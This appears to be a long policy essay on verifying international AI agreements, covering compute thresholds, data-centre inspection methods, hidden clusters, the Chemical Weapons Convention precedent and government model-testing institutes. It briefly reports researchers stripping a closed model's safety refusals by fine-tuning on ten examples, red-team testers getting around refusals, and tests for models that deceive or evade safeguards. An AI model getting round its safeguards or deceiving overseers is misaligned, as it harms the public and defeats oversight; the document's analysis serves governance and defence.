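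Limits on the speed of a computing cluster and limits on the size of a training run need to match, but the commonly cited figures do not. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that regulatory proposals often cite a cluster speed of 10^20 operations a second, or a training run of 10^25 FLOP. A cluster that fast is equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips. An owner who stayed just below the speed limit would not have to declare the cluster, yet could complete more than a hundred runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year.

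A threshold set as a number of chips would also go out of date with each new generation. If a new chip did four times as much work as an H100, fewer than 2,000 of them could do the work of 7,900 H100s, so the rule should specify operations per second. Memory speed and the connections between chips also affect what a cluster can train. Al Ramiah and colleagues would leave those for follow-up checks, because they are too complicated to serve as a clear trigger.

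### Krawec's comparison of 24 tools

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, lists 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to evaluate countries and looks for an AI equivalent of each, both for model development and for compute. To assess feasibility, she asks how technically complex each equivalent would be, whether it would require cooperation between governments, who would be willing and able to set it up, and whether that would take about a year or much longer. She takes no position on whether the world needs an AI agency.

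Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail and rates an open-source database highest. The IAEA's version searches news, scientific journals, company announcements and social media for nuclear keywords and adds new items twice a day. Software tags each item by country and ranks its likely relevance, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting its mistakes. A version for monitoring AI could collect model releases, patents and data on chip shipments. Krawec rates its feasibility high because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or developer.

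Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some governments tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate. AI developers already publish "system cards", which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and they could add incident reports or summaries of the compute they used. Such reporting depends on the developers' goodwill, though Krawec thinks the threat of legislation might encourage it.

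She gives a hardware inventory a low rating. It would be modelled on the itemised list of nuclear material that plants submit to the IAEA. Operators would confidentially report every chip, memory unit and cooling system in a data centre. This would require a central body with the power to demand such lists, and none exists.

These ratings are Krawec's judgement of how easily someone could start using a tool, and they are a poor guide to how much it would reveal. A developer with a secret cluster would not report it voluntarily, and a public database would include it only after a leak or a careless announcement. Any serious accounting would start from the inventory. The inventory is rated low mainly because no agency exists, so its rating is a weak argument against creating one.

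### The objection that AI is unlike uranium

Critics of the IAEA model doubt that counting chips measures the right thing. Chatham House points out that software leaves none of the physical traces that inspectors use to detect bomb materials. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, adds that nobody has yet established how AI could cause a global catastrophe, and that governments will not act together until they agree on what the danger is. Hatz lists Stewart among the critics who also stress that AI is digital and hard to detect.

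There is also no fixed amount of compute that makes AI dangerous. The IAEA can keep 8 kg of plutonium as its "significant quantity" for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, argues that a "significant quantity" of compute would keep changing because it depends on how good the algorithms are.

Horowitz and Kahn accept that compute is the closest thing AI has to uranium but think it is too hard to withhold. They expect the few companies that dominate chip-making to lose their lead eventually, since Chinese firms have strong reasons to catch up. They also argue that the strategic value of AI rises gradually, because a slightly better model is only slightly more useful, whereas even a single old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position.

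If that last argument is right and value rises gradually, a developer who exceeds a training limit by 10 per cent gains very little, so inspectors can concentrate on large violations. The IAEA has less room for error, because one missing significant quantity might become a bomb. An AI agency would lose this advantage if a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, appeared suddenly just above the limit.

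The growth of training runs supports Belfield's reply that training, at least, still depends on physical hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train the top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in 14 years, or about 4.5 each year. Developers found more efficient methods throughout that period but used them to build better models rather than to save chips. As long as this continues, anyone training frontier models will need a very large and visible amount of hardware.

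The reply is strong for the leading developers and much weaker for those who follow them. Belfield writes that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training over distant sites. Hatz notes that even Girish Sastry and colleagues, in a leading work in favour of compute governance, acknowledge limits to the comparison with uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and a trained model, once released, has no nuclear parallel.

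### How quickly a threshold wears out

The table takes a model that needs 10^26 FLOP to train today and shows how many H100s could match it in a year-long run as methods improve. It uses the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assumed, and also a sixfold gain because such estimates are uncertain.

| Years from now | At 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP; 7,900 chips | 10^26 FLOP; 7,900 chips |
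| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP; 2,600 chips | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP; 1,300 chips |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP; 880 chips | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP; 220 chips |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP; 290 chips | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP; 37 chips |

At the faster rate, a job that only a large data centre can do today would need 37 chips in three years. Those chips would cost a little over $1 million at 2025 prices, which a university department could afford. Faster chips would lower the number further. But the table's figures hold only if every improvement works as well in small runs as in large ones, and some may not.

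A training threshold also leaves out the compute used to run a finished model. People can get better results from the same weights by letting the model work on a problem for longer, or by having it produce many answers and keeping the best. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, OpenAI's leading model in late 2022, fell more than 280-fold in under two years, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index survey, which Gomes cites.

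The boundary between training and use is unclear. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt a task many times and then trains it on the attempts that went well. Much of the computation goes into the attempts, so a rule has to state whether they count as training.

A developer could also avoid the rules by spreading a run over several sites, if the rules apply to each site separately. Ten sites with 790 chips each could together complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year without any of them reaching a declaration line of 1,000 chips. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange huge amounts of data, but Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 2025 research from Google DeepMind that achieved similar results with about a hundredth of the usual connection speed. An agency could respond by adding up all the chips that an owner or customer controls, or by setting the line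 for a single site very low, as the MIRI draft does at 16 chips.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher" model. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A student with 8 billion weights that learns from a trillion tokens would therefore need about 4.8 × 10^22 operations (FLOP), which would take 100 chips about two weeks. The student will usually be weaker than its teacher, but better than its compute total would suggest. That total excludes the compute used to train the teacher unless the rules require it to be included.

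Released weights are the most serious limit on counting chips, because anyone can download a trained model instead of training one. People can run compressed versions of many of these models on a home computer. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes. A government would need chips to run a downloaded model for many users, and an agency could count those, but a small group that wanted to misuse the model might need only one or two machines.

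Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but others can undo this training with very little compute. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of one of OpenAI's closed models with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. They used a service that let customers adapt the model, so keeping the weights secret does not by itself prevent this.

The compute thresholds in European Union law miss the removal of safeguards. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the European Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Someone who modifies an existing model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and removing safeguards takes far too little compute to count as significant.

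Gomes would build checks into the chips that run open-weight models rather than have governments ban open weights. Countries without large clusters depend on these models, and he expects a ban to push users towards suppliers that nobody supervises. The checks might work for large deployments in future data centres, but, as he acknowledges, older chips without them will remain in use.

Counting chips is more robust than counting the operations in a training run. Running a model heavily and training one across many sites both require chips, so a chip registry would still show who has the capacity to do either. Neither count reveals much about small distilled models or downloaded ones.

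### Revising the threshold

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a panel of experts that would regularly revise the training threshold and could act quickly. The EU already lets the Commission change its figures without the full approval of Parliament. The panel would choose a new threshold by testing models on a broad set of tasks. If a new model matched an older leading one with a tenth of the compute, the panel could reduce the threshold to about a tenth. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a large safety margin because such tests are still imprecise.

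Belfield, however, expects the threshold to rise over time, so that it covers only a few frontier systems. If the compute of the largest runs keeps growing 4.5 times a year, a threshold that follows the frontier would rise from 10^26 to about 9 × 10^27 FLOP in three years, while one that follows a fixed level of ability would fall to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, even at the slower rate of progress. The two would then differ by a factor of about 2,500, so no single number could serve both purposes.

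An agency could use two thresholds instead. Developers above the high one would have to submit to tests and security checks, while those above only the low one would just have to report their work. The low threshold would become harder to administer each year, because every time the panel reduced it, more companies and universities would have to report, and eventually there would be too many for the agency to check.

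The high threshold would remain useful for longer, because the developer with the most compute will often be the first to reach a new ability. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a run of 10^27 FLOP, and nobody monitors runs below 10^25. If the agency tests the model and recognises the danger, governments could strengthen their defences and the agency could lower its thresholds before others can reproduce the ability with a hundredth of the compute. That would take about four years if efficiency improves threefold each year, and two and a half years if it improves sixfold. Distillation could shorten this period considerably, and it would end immediately if the developer released the weights or a thief copied them.

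## Inspecting data centres

A chip count shows how much computing power a company has, but not what the company does with it. Inspectors would therefore need to check whether the declared chips are doing what their owner declared, and whether there are other chips that nobody declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) build their analysis in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* around these two questions. They add that the system is only about as good as its weakest check, because a government that wants to cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to notice.

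Inspectors could not tell from a visit alone what the declared chips are being used for. Racks of servers look the same whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' emails. An operator can also switch them to an innocent job within minutes, whereas a container of plutonium weighs the same the day after an inspection as the day before. Inspectors therefore need a trustworthy record of what the chips did between visits.

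### Six layers of verification

Baker, of the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, three technical and three that depend on people. They think each layer could eventually be enough on its own to answer both questions, at least for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

Inspectors could get the most detailed information from the AI chips themselves. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software. That software could log each job and sign the log with a secret key stored in the chip, and inspectors could then check the log to see which code and data had produced a model. Chips could also be designed to run only with regularly renewed permission, which would make a hidden cluster useless.

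On-chip checks require inspectors to trust whoever designed and made the chip. Under an agreement between the United States and China, Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia's chips, and American inspectors would have to trust Huawei's. The technology also has a poor security record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot repair flaws in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Some AI chips already have features for on-chip checks, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried them in confidential safety tests with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the current versions.

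A second layer of inspection would monitor the traffic between chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results during training. Network taps would copy a random sample of this traffic, and analysts would compare it with what the declared job should produce. The host has to trust that the tap is not being used to spy on or sabotage the data centre, and inspectors need to know that the host has not altered the tap. Taps can be fitted to existing data centres, but they may miss traffic between neighbouring chips, whose connections are often proprietary. Inspectors cannot read encrypted traffic unless the host shares the key. Nobody yet has a complete method for proving from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared job.

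Sensors for power, temperature or electromagnetic signals are simpler. Inspectors would use the readings to estimate how much computing the chips had done and check whether the declared jobs account for it. If the owner says that a rack of 32 H100s was idle while the meter shows more than 20 kilowatts, the owner would need to explain the discrepancy.

Sensors cannot identify a job, so inspectors would also rerun parts of it. Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick one, repeat the next training steps with the declared data and code on computers they trust, and check whether the result is close to the next saved copy. Repeating 1 per cent of a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 79 H100s a year. The method could fail if an operator forged training records that pass the test, or hid a small job within the sensors' margin of error.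 The sensors could be added to existing hardware, but the tests for forged records still need research.

Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner. Employees would confidentially see some of what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly in person, and perhaps receive a reward for reporting a false declaration. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors from the company, and Google DeepMind's paper on its Gemini models lists 1,254, so a large violation would normally have many witnesses. These programmes don't depend on trust in new equipment, but employees must believe that inspectors can protect them, which is hard when their own government is behind the violation. A government could also limit knowledge of the violation to a few loyal people, and it will need fewer of them as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

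In interviews, inspectors would ask many employees the same narrow questions and look for contradictions. This does not depend on anyone wanting to come forward. Inspectors could also use interviews now, but their reliability is just as uncertain because it depends on how well people can agree on a lie. Better lie detectors would help, but governments could abuse them, so Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them.

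The last layer is national intelligence, meaning spies, intercepted messages and hacking. It is already in use and does not need the other side's cooperation. However, other governments have to trust an intelligence service that may be unwilling to show its evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent, which seems overstated. Whistleblowing and interviews both fail if the few people who know about a violation are loyal and well rehearsed, and human spies would then learn little too. Network taps and sensors both need tamper-proof enclosures and trusted computers to analyse their data. Six layers would protect an agency better than one, but a single well-organised deception could defeat several at once.

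### Two other assessments from 2025

Harack, Trager and colleagues rely less on people in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They think employees' testimony is too unreliable to support an agreement by itself, though it could be set up quickly as a second line of defence. They are more hopeful about separate devices such as network taps, which they say governments might design, build and install after as little as several months of focused work. New features inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's hardware.

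Harack and colleagues also start from harsher assumptions. They suppose that developers can train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to check small sites too. Even so, they conclude that governments could not verify rules about computing in data centres today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect rules about AI-enabled weapons to stay hard to verify, because the devices move around and armies keep them secret.

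The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board reported in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that experts disagreed on whether verification hardware could work between rival states. Estimates for reaching production at scale ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The Board suggested starting with advance notice of large training runs, which cloud companies would check before renting out the chips. Developers could still try to avoid controls by renting chips in another country.

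The three documents share contributors, so they are not three independent confirmations. Miles Brundage is an author of both longer reports, and he, Baker, Harack and Trager all took part in the expert discussion behind the UN brief. The field is small, its members mostly know one another's work, and few outsiders have yet tried to break the proposed systems.

### How many racks to check

IAEA inspectors do not open every container in a store, and AI inspectors would not have to examine every rack. The IAEA plans random checks with this formula:

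**n = N(1 − β^(1/d))**

Here N is the number of items, d is the number that someone has falsified, and β is the chance of missing all of them that inspectors are willing to accept. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 racks and its operator has falsified the records of 10. Inspectors who want a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one set β at 0.05:

**n = 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) = 1,000 × (1 − 0.741) ≈ 259**

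Each falsified rack has a 74.1 per cent chance of being left out of a sample of that size, so the chance that all ten are left out is 0.741 to the tenth power, or 5 per cent.

| Falsified racks among 1,000 | Racks to check for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 5 | 451 |
| 10 | 259 |
| 50 | 59 |
| 250 | 12 |

Inspectors do not know how many racks an operator has falsified, so they must decide how large a violation they want to catch. If each rack holds 32 H100s, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take ten racks about two and a half years. A run of 10^26 FLOP within a year would take nearly 250 racks, and a sample of 12 would probably include at least one of them. Spreading the 250 racks over 25 such data centres would not help the operator much, because inspectors who checked 12 racks at each site would have the same overall chance of finding a falsified rack.

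All these figures assume that a check always detects a falsified rack. If a check worked only half the time, inspectors would need to examine 518 racks instead of 259. If it worked a quarter of the time, checking all 1,000 would give a 94 per cent chance of detection. These adjusted figures still assume that each check succeeds or fails independently. An operator who has learned how to fool a sensor can probably fool it on every rack, in which case a bigger sample would not help. Inspectors would do better to check the same racks by two unrelated methods, such as a power meter and a rerun of the job.

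The operator must also be unable to rewrite the records after learning which racks the inspectors have chosen. Harack and colleagues would use cryptographic commitments, which are short strings calculated from data. A string does not reveal the data, but it no longer matches if the operator later changes them. A data centre could hand over strings throughout the year and show the underlying records only for the racks in the sample.

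### Finding undeclared data centres

An undeclared cluster may be hidden inside a declared data centre. Baker and colleagues propose adopting the IAEA's practice of comparing a building with its plans during construction, so that inspectors can spot hidden rooms. A secret site elsewhere is a harder problem because inspectors first have to find it.

Electricity use can help inspectors find large data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip including servers. Power lines for a site of that size are visible from above. Scher and colleagues add that governments can share electricity data more easily than most intelligence, but some factories use as much power as a large data centre. They suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that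 none has become a secret data centre. Power data is thus fairly reliable for finding large users on a public grid, but much less reliable for identifying what they do or finding sites with their own generators. The nuclear reactors on some warships, for example, could supply 100,000 chips.

Satellite images can show construction and cooling equipment, the feature that best distinguishes a data centre from other large buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider satellites reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts. The 7,900 H100s that could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a year would need close to that much power. If better methods cut the number of chips needed to a third, as they might within a year, the run would need only about 3.4 megawatts, and satellites might miss it. They would almost certainly miss a site that only ran a finished model.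 A security specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said that eight to sixteen chips can be enough to run a frontier-level system.

Sales records cover more of the world's chips, but they identify a chip's owner and not necessarily the building it is in. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, which had located the data centres housing only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips but could name the companies that owned 15.7 million. Epoch searched only for large sites and used public information, so an agency with access to company accounts should do better. Still, if the 4.5 million chips without a known owner were all as fast as an H100, they could fill 570 clusters of the size above. Most are probably in ordinary use, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

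Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden sites will fail before the other checks do. They find that existing proposals cover this search less than they cover the monitoring of known sites. Their best remedy is a registry of new chips. If it worked, the agency would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of an agreement.

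Informants and spies can find sites that leave no visible trace. A secret data centre needs builders, electricians and technicians, and one of them may reveal it. Nobody can quantify how often this would work. Inspectors might learn of a site years late or only after a war, as happened with Iraq's hidden enrichment programme.

A data centre hidden from satellites may still be detectable in other ways. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider training a model on the seabed, where water would carry off the heat. They think satellites would probably not detect a working cluster's heat except in calm, shallow water. But the cluster would need submarine-sized steel pressure vessels, which only 14 to 17 countries have the shipyards to build, and power cables, which perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay.

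Maintenance would be an even bigger problem underwater. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand. Teague and colleagues therefore think a data centre is more likely to be hidden underground or disguised as a factory than placed underwater.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

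Most large data centres belong to private companies, and the best precedent for sending international inspectors into private industry is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997. Companies use some of the ingredients of chemical weapons to make pesticides, plastics and medicines, so governments have to declare plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts. By June 2014 the convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), had carried out more than 5,500 inspections of all kinds in over 80 countries, according to the American Chemical Society. Inspectors had been to more than 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites.

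Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are cooperative, and inspectors mainly check that the declaration is correct. For chemicals with fairly few peaceful uses, the OPCW gives 48 hours' notice and inspectors may stay for up to 96 hours. For chemicals that industry uses in bulk, it gives 120 hours' notice and the visit lasts no more than a day. An AI agency could likewise spend more time at sites capable of frontier training than at ordinary cloud data centres. But long notice matters less at a chemical plant, where equipment often holds traces of the chemicals it has processed. A data centre can change jobs in minutes, so two days' notice would make sense only if a trusted device had already recorded what the chips were doing.

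Under the convention, any member can also request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, including at undeclared sites, and the host has no right to refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land and may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. Meanwhile, the inspectors watch its exits. In those four and a half days, the staff of a secret data centre could easily erase everything on its computers, but they would struggle to remove several thousand chips unseen and could hardly remove the cooling plant and power supply. Inspectors could therefore establish that a data centre existed, but might not be able to tell what it had been used for.

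No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection. The United States accused Iran of violations in the convention's first years but did not ask for one. Requesting one means publicly accusing another government, and the accuser may have to reveal how it got its information. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed, and a cheat that has hidden its work well looks innocent. The accused may also demand an inspection in return. Governments have gentler options. They can ask the Executive Council to clarify a suspicious situation, and if that does not resolve their doubts within 60 days, they can request a special session of all members.

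*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites after a chemical attack in Douma. Their choice suggests that governments have little trust in the procedure, even in a serious case. A 1998 US law also weakens it by letting the president refuse an inspection in the United States on national security grounds. The longer nobody uses a challenge inspection, the more hostile the first request will seem. An AI agency could avoid this by picking some sites at random each year for short-notice visits, so that a visit would not imply an accusation.

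Syria shows the limits of checking what a government declares. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By June 2014 ships had taken the last of the declared stock abroad for destruction. But OPCW experts kept finding gaps in the declaration, and Syria repeatedly amended it. In 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had carried out chemical attacks in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been part of Syria's chemical weapons programme.

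The inspectors checked Syria's declared stock well, but those checks could not reveal what Syria had left out. They found some of the omissions by taking samples, which contained traces of undeclared chemicals. AI inspectors would have no such samples to take, so they would depend even more on sales records and informants.

### Letting inspectors in without losing secrets

Inspectors need access to data centres, and anyone with access might steal from them. Companies worry most about their model weights, since a thief who copies them gets the product of the whole training run. Governments also have military and intelligence work to protect. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. They cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared that what they learned about his security services would help foreign powers attack him. They also note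 that the tradeoff disappears when a rival already knows everything the inspectors could reveal.

Like the IAEA under the Additional Protocol, the chemical inspectorate protects secrets through managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, and have inspectors choose at random which rooms to enter. These methods work when the secrets are separate from the suspected violation. In a data centre the two are often the same, because inspectors have to learn about the model the company wants to hide, and logging off the computers would prevent them from examining it.

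AI agencies would therefore need managed access through hardware and software. Part of the solution is equipment that both sides build or examine together. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same simple, public design, watch the devices being made, and take some apart at random. The devices would stay off the internet so they could not send out secrets or receive an order to cause damage. Harack and colleagues point out that these devices do not need the most advanced chips, so joint production in an older factory is possible.

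Another safeguard is to let inspectors learn only whether a test passed or failed. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, contains 8 trillion bits. Inspectors who received 1,000 yes-or-no answers a day would need about 22 million years to extract that much. But the limit protects weights much better than it protects small secrets. One answer is enough to reveal whether a cluster is doing military work, so both sides would still have to agree on which questions inspectors may ask.

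Proposals differ on where the test should run. Baker and colleagues describe one arrangement in which inspectors would provide and run the computers in a closed room, while the host guarded the area around it and checked what left. Harack and colleagues would instead send encrypted data to a neutral data centre that the parties had built and secured together. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper published by MIRI, rejects that transfer and proposes keeping confidential data at the monitored site, even when it is encrypted. Keeping the data on site should reassure companies more, but every large site would then need its own secure place for analysis.

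No one has yet shown that any of these systems can withstand an attack by a major government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warned that the confidentiality features in current AI chips are probably not secure against every state. Harack and colleagues say that the design of a neutral data centre and the security of existing chips against very sophisticated attacks still need research. MIRI's published design could in principle use off-the-shelf parts, but MIRI was still inviting critics to find flaws on paper before anyone tested it in a laboratory.

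Governments that wanted an agreement before the technology was ready could use a cruder method. Koopmanschap and Barten, following Scher and colleagues, propose switching off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify and having the inspectors confirm that the chips stay off. Inspectors would learn almost nothing secret from an idle chip, but the owners would lose the use of hardware that cost billions of dollars. Few governments would impose that loss on their own companies unless they were already very frightened.

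## Testing models and reporting accidents

An agency could also examine models instead of chips, testing each frontier model before release and collecting reports of serious accidents. This would reveal little about secret projects, since nobody would submit a forbidden model for testing. The agency would still need hardware checks to find those. But governments could start testing much sooner, because several already run such tests.

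### What national institutes do

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 in the government's technology department. It is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests frontier models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The American equivalent opened in 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency.

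A developer typically gives an institute access to a model some days or weeks before release. Testers ask the model for help with tasks that would worry a security service, such as growing a dangerous virus or breaking into a practice computer network, and specialists judge the results. The testers also try to get around the model's refusals, as criminals will. They report to the developer, who decides whether to change the model or delay its release.

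In both countries this cooperation has been voluntary. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the American institute got early access to the two companies' models through non-binding memoranda. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies still choose whether to grant access, and do so under confidentiality agreements, one release at a time.

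Sixteen companies made a broader promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024. They agreed to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training" and to share details they could not publish with trusted bodies such as their home governments (Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*). Foreign governments gain little from that wording. The EU has firmer powers because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

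Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024. The network has no treaty and cannot require anyone to hand over a model, so its members mostly compare methods. In their first joint exercise, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, several languages, and how often it hallucinated. Anyone could download that model, so the exercise did not test whether one government would let another examine an unreleased one.

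The American institute has also struggled to keep a director. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had earlier replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. An international agency would also have difficulty finding a director without industry ties, since most people who know how to test a frontier model learned it at a company that makes one.

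### The American block on British testing

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the British institute test it first. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had received access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. The US government wanted to ensure the models were secure before partners received them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

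Around 11 October, the administration dropped the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The sequence of events is still partly unclear. LBC presents the White House request as the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but that model came out three weeks before the press reported the request. A US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, but the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so there may have been no settled policy.

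Britain's access depended on a decision in Washington, even though Britain is a close ally of the United States and has the most experienced testers of any government. An international agency with Chinese or Russian staff could expect more suspicion. It would need a written right of access from the host government, comparable to a safeguards agreement, and a deadline after which that government could no longer delay access by saying its own tests were unfinished.

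### The standards body Hassabis proposed

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sets out a plan to make testing routine. The United States would first set up a standards body, which other countries would then use as a starting point for shared international rules. Hassabis models this body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

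The leading AI companies would provide most of the money, which Hassabis thinks the body needs to hire first-rate staff and run large tests. His essay proposes a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he added that independent members should hold a majority.

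A model would count as "frontier-class" if it scored above certain levels on a set of tests, which the body would update regularly. Smaller developers whose models scored below those levels would be exempt. This threshold can catch a capable model trained with little compute, which a FLOP limit would miss. But nobody can score a model before it exists, so the threshold gives no warning of a dangerous training run. A developer that wanted to avoid review would also have reason to make its model look weak.

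At first, companies would voluntarily hand over each frontier-class model up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States, regardless of where it was made or whether its weights were public. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattack and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. They would revise the tests perhaps every three months. Companies would initially help write the tests, but the body would later develop its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass.

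Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate "a slowdown in development" among the leading companies if the danger becomes serious enough. He does not explain who would decide this or how to confirm that a company had slowed down. Tests of finished models would not show how fast a company was training the next one, so the body would probably need access to data centres too. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might also break American competition law unless the government authorised it.

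Rivals quickly praised the plan, with Altman calling it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk calling it a good starting point, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*. Kahn writes that the White House was considering a similar body under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Amodei prefers a government agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. In the Financial Times, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would certify countries as well as companies, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

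Bengio accepted the practical reasons for starting with voluntary rules but wanted a precise timetable for making them mandatory, along with independent audits. Others doubted that companies would pay for a strict regulator. Kahn's objection matters more for an international agency. He argues that a government building a model for its own army would not need the American market and could ignore the scheme. The same gap exists inside companies, because a developer can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it.

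Nguyen and colleagues also raise a security problem. A body with early access to every leading company's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be secret. They suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. Most governments would not want all the others to read a precise account of how a model breaks into power stations, so an international agency would have to decide which member governments could see the classified details.

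### Evaluators inside the companies

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI companies, where they could see models earlier. He committed Anthropic to admitting them whether or not its rivals did the same, and wanted industry coordination and then global cooperation to follow. Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Neither pledge is legally binding, and because OpenAI's depends on what Anthropic does, a narrow arrangement at Anthropic would require little of OpenAI.

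Embedded evaluators could watch a model during training and internal use, which a 30-day review before release would miss. Their value depends on who picks them, what they may see, and whether they can report a problem without the company's consent. A government can refuse a particular IAEA inspector but cannot send someone of its own instead. The American nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants full-time and reassigns them after some years so they do not grow too close to the staff.

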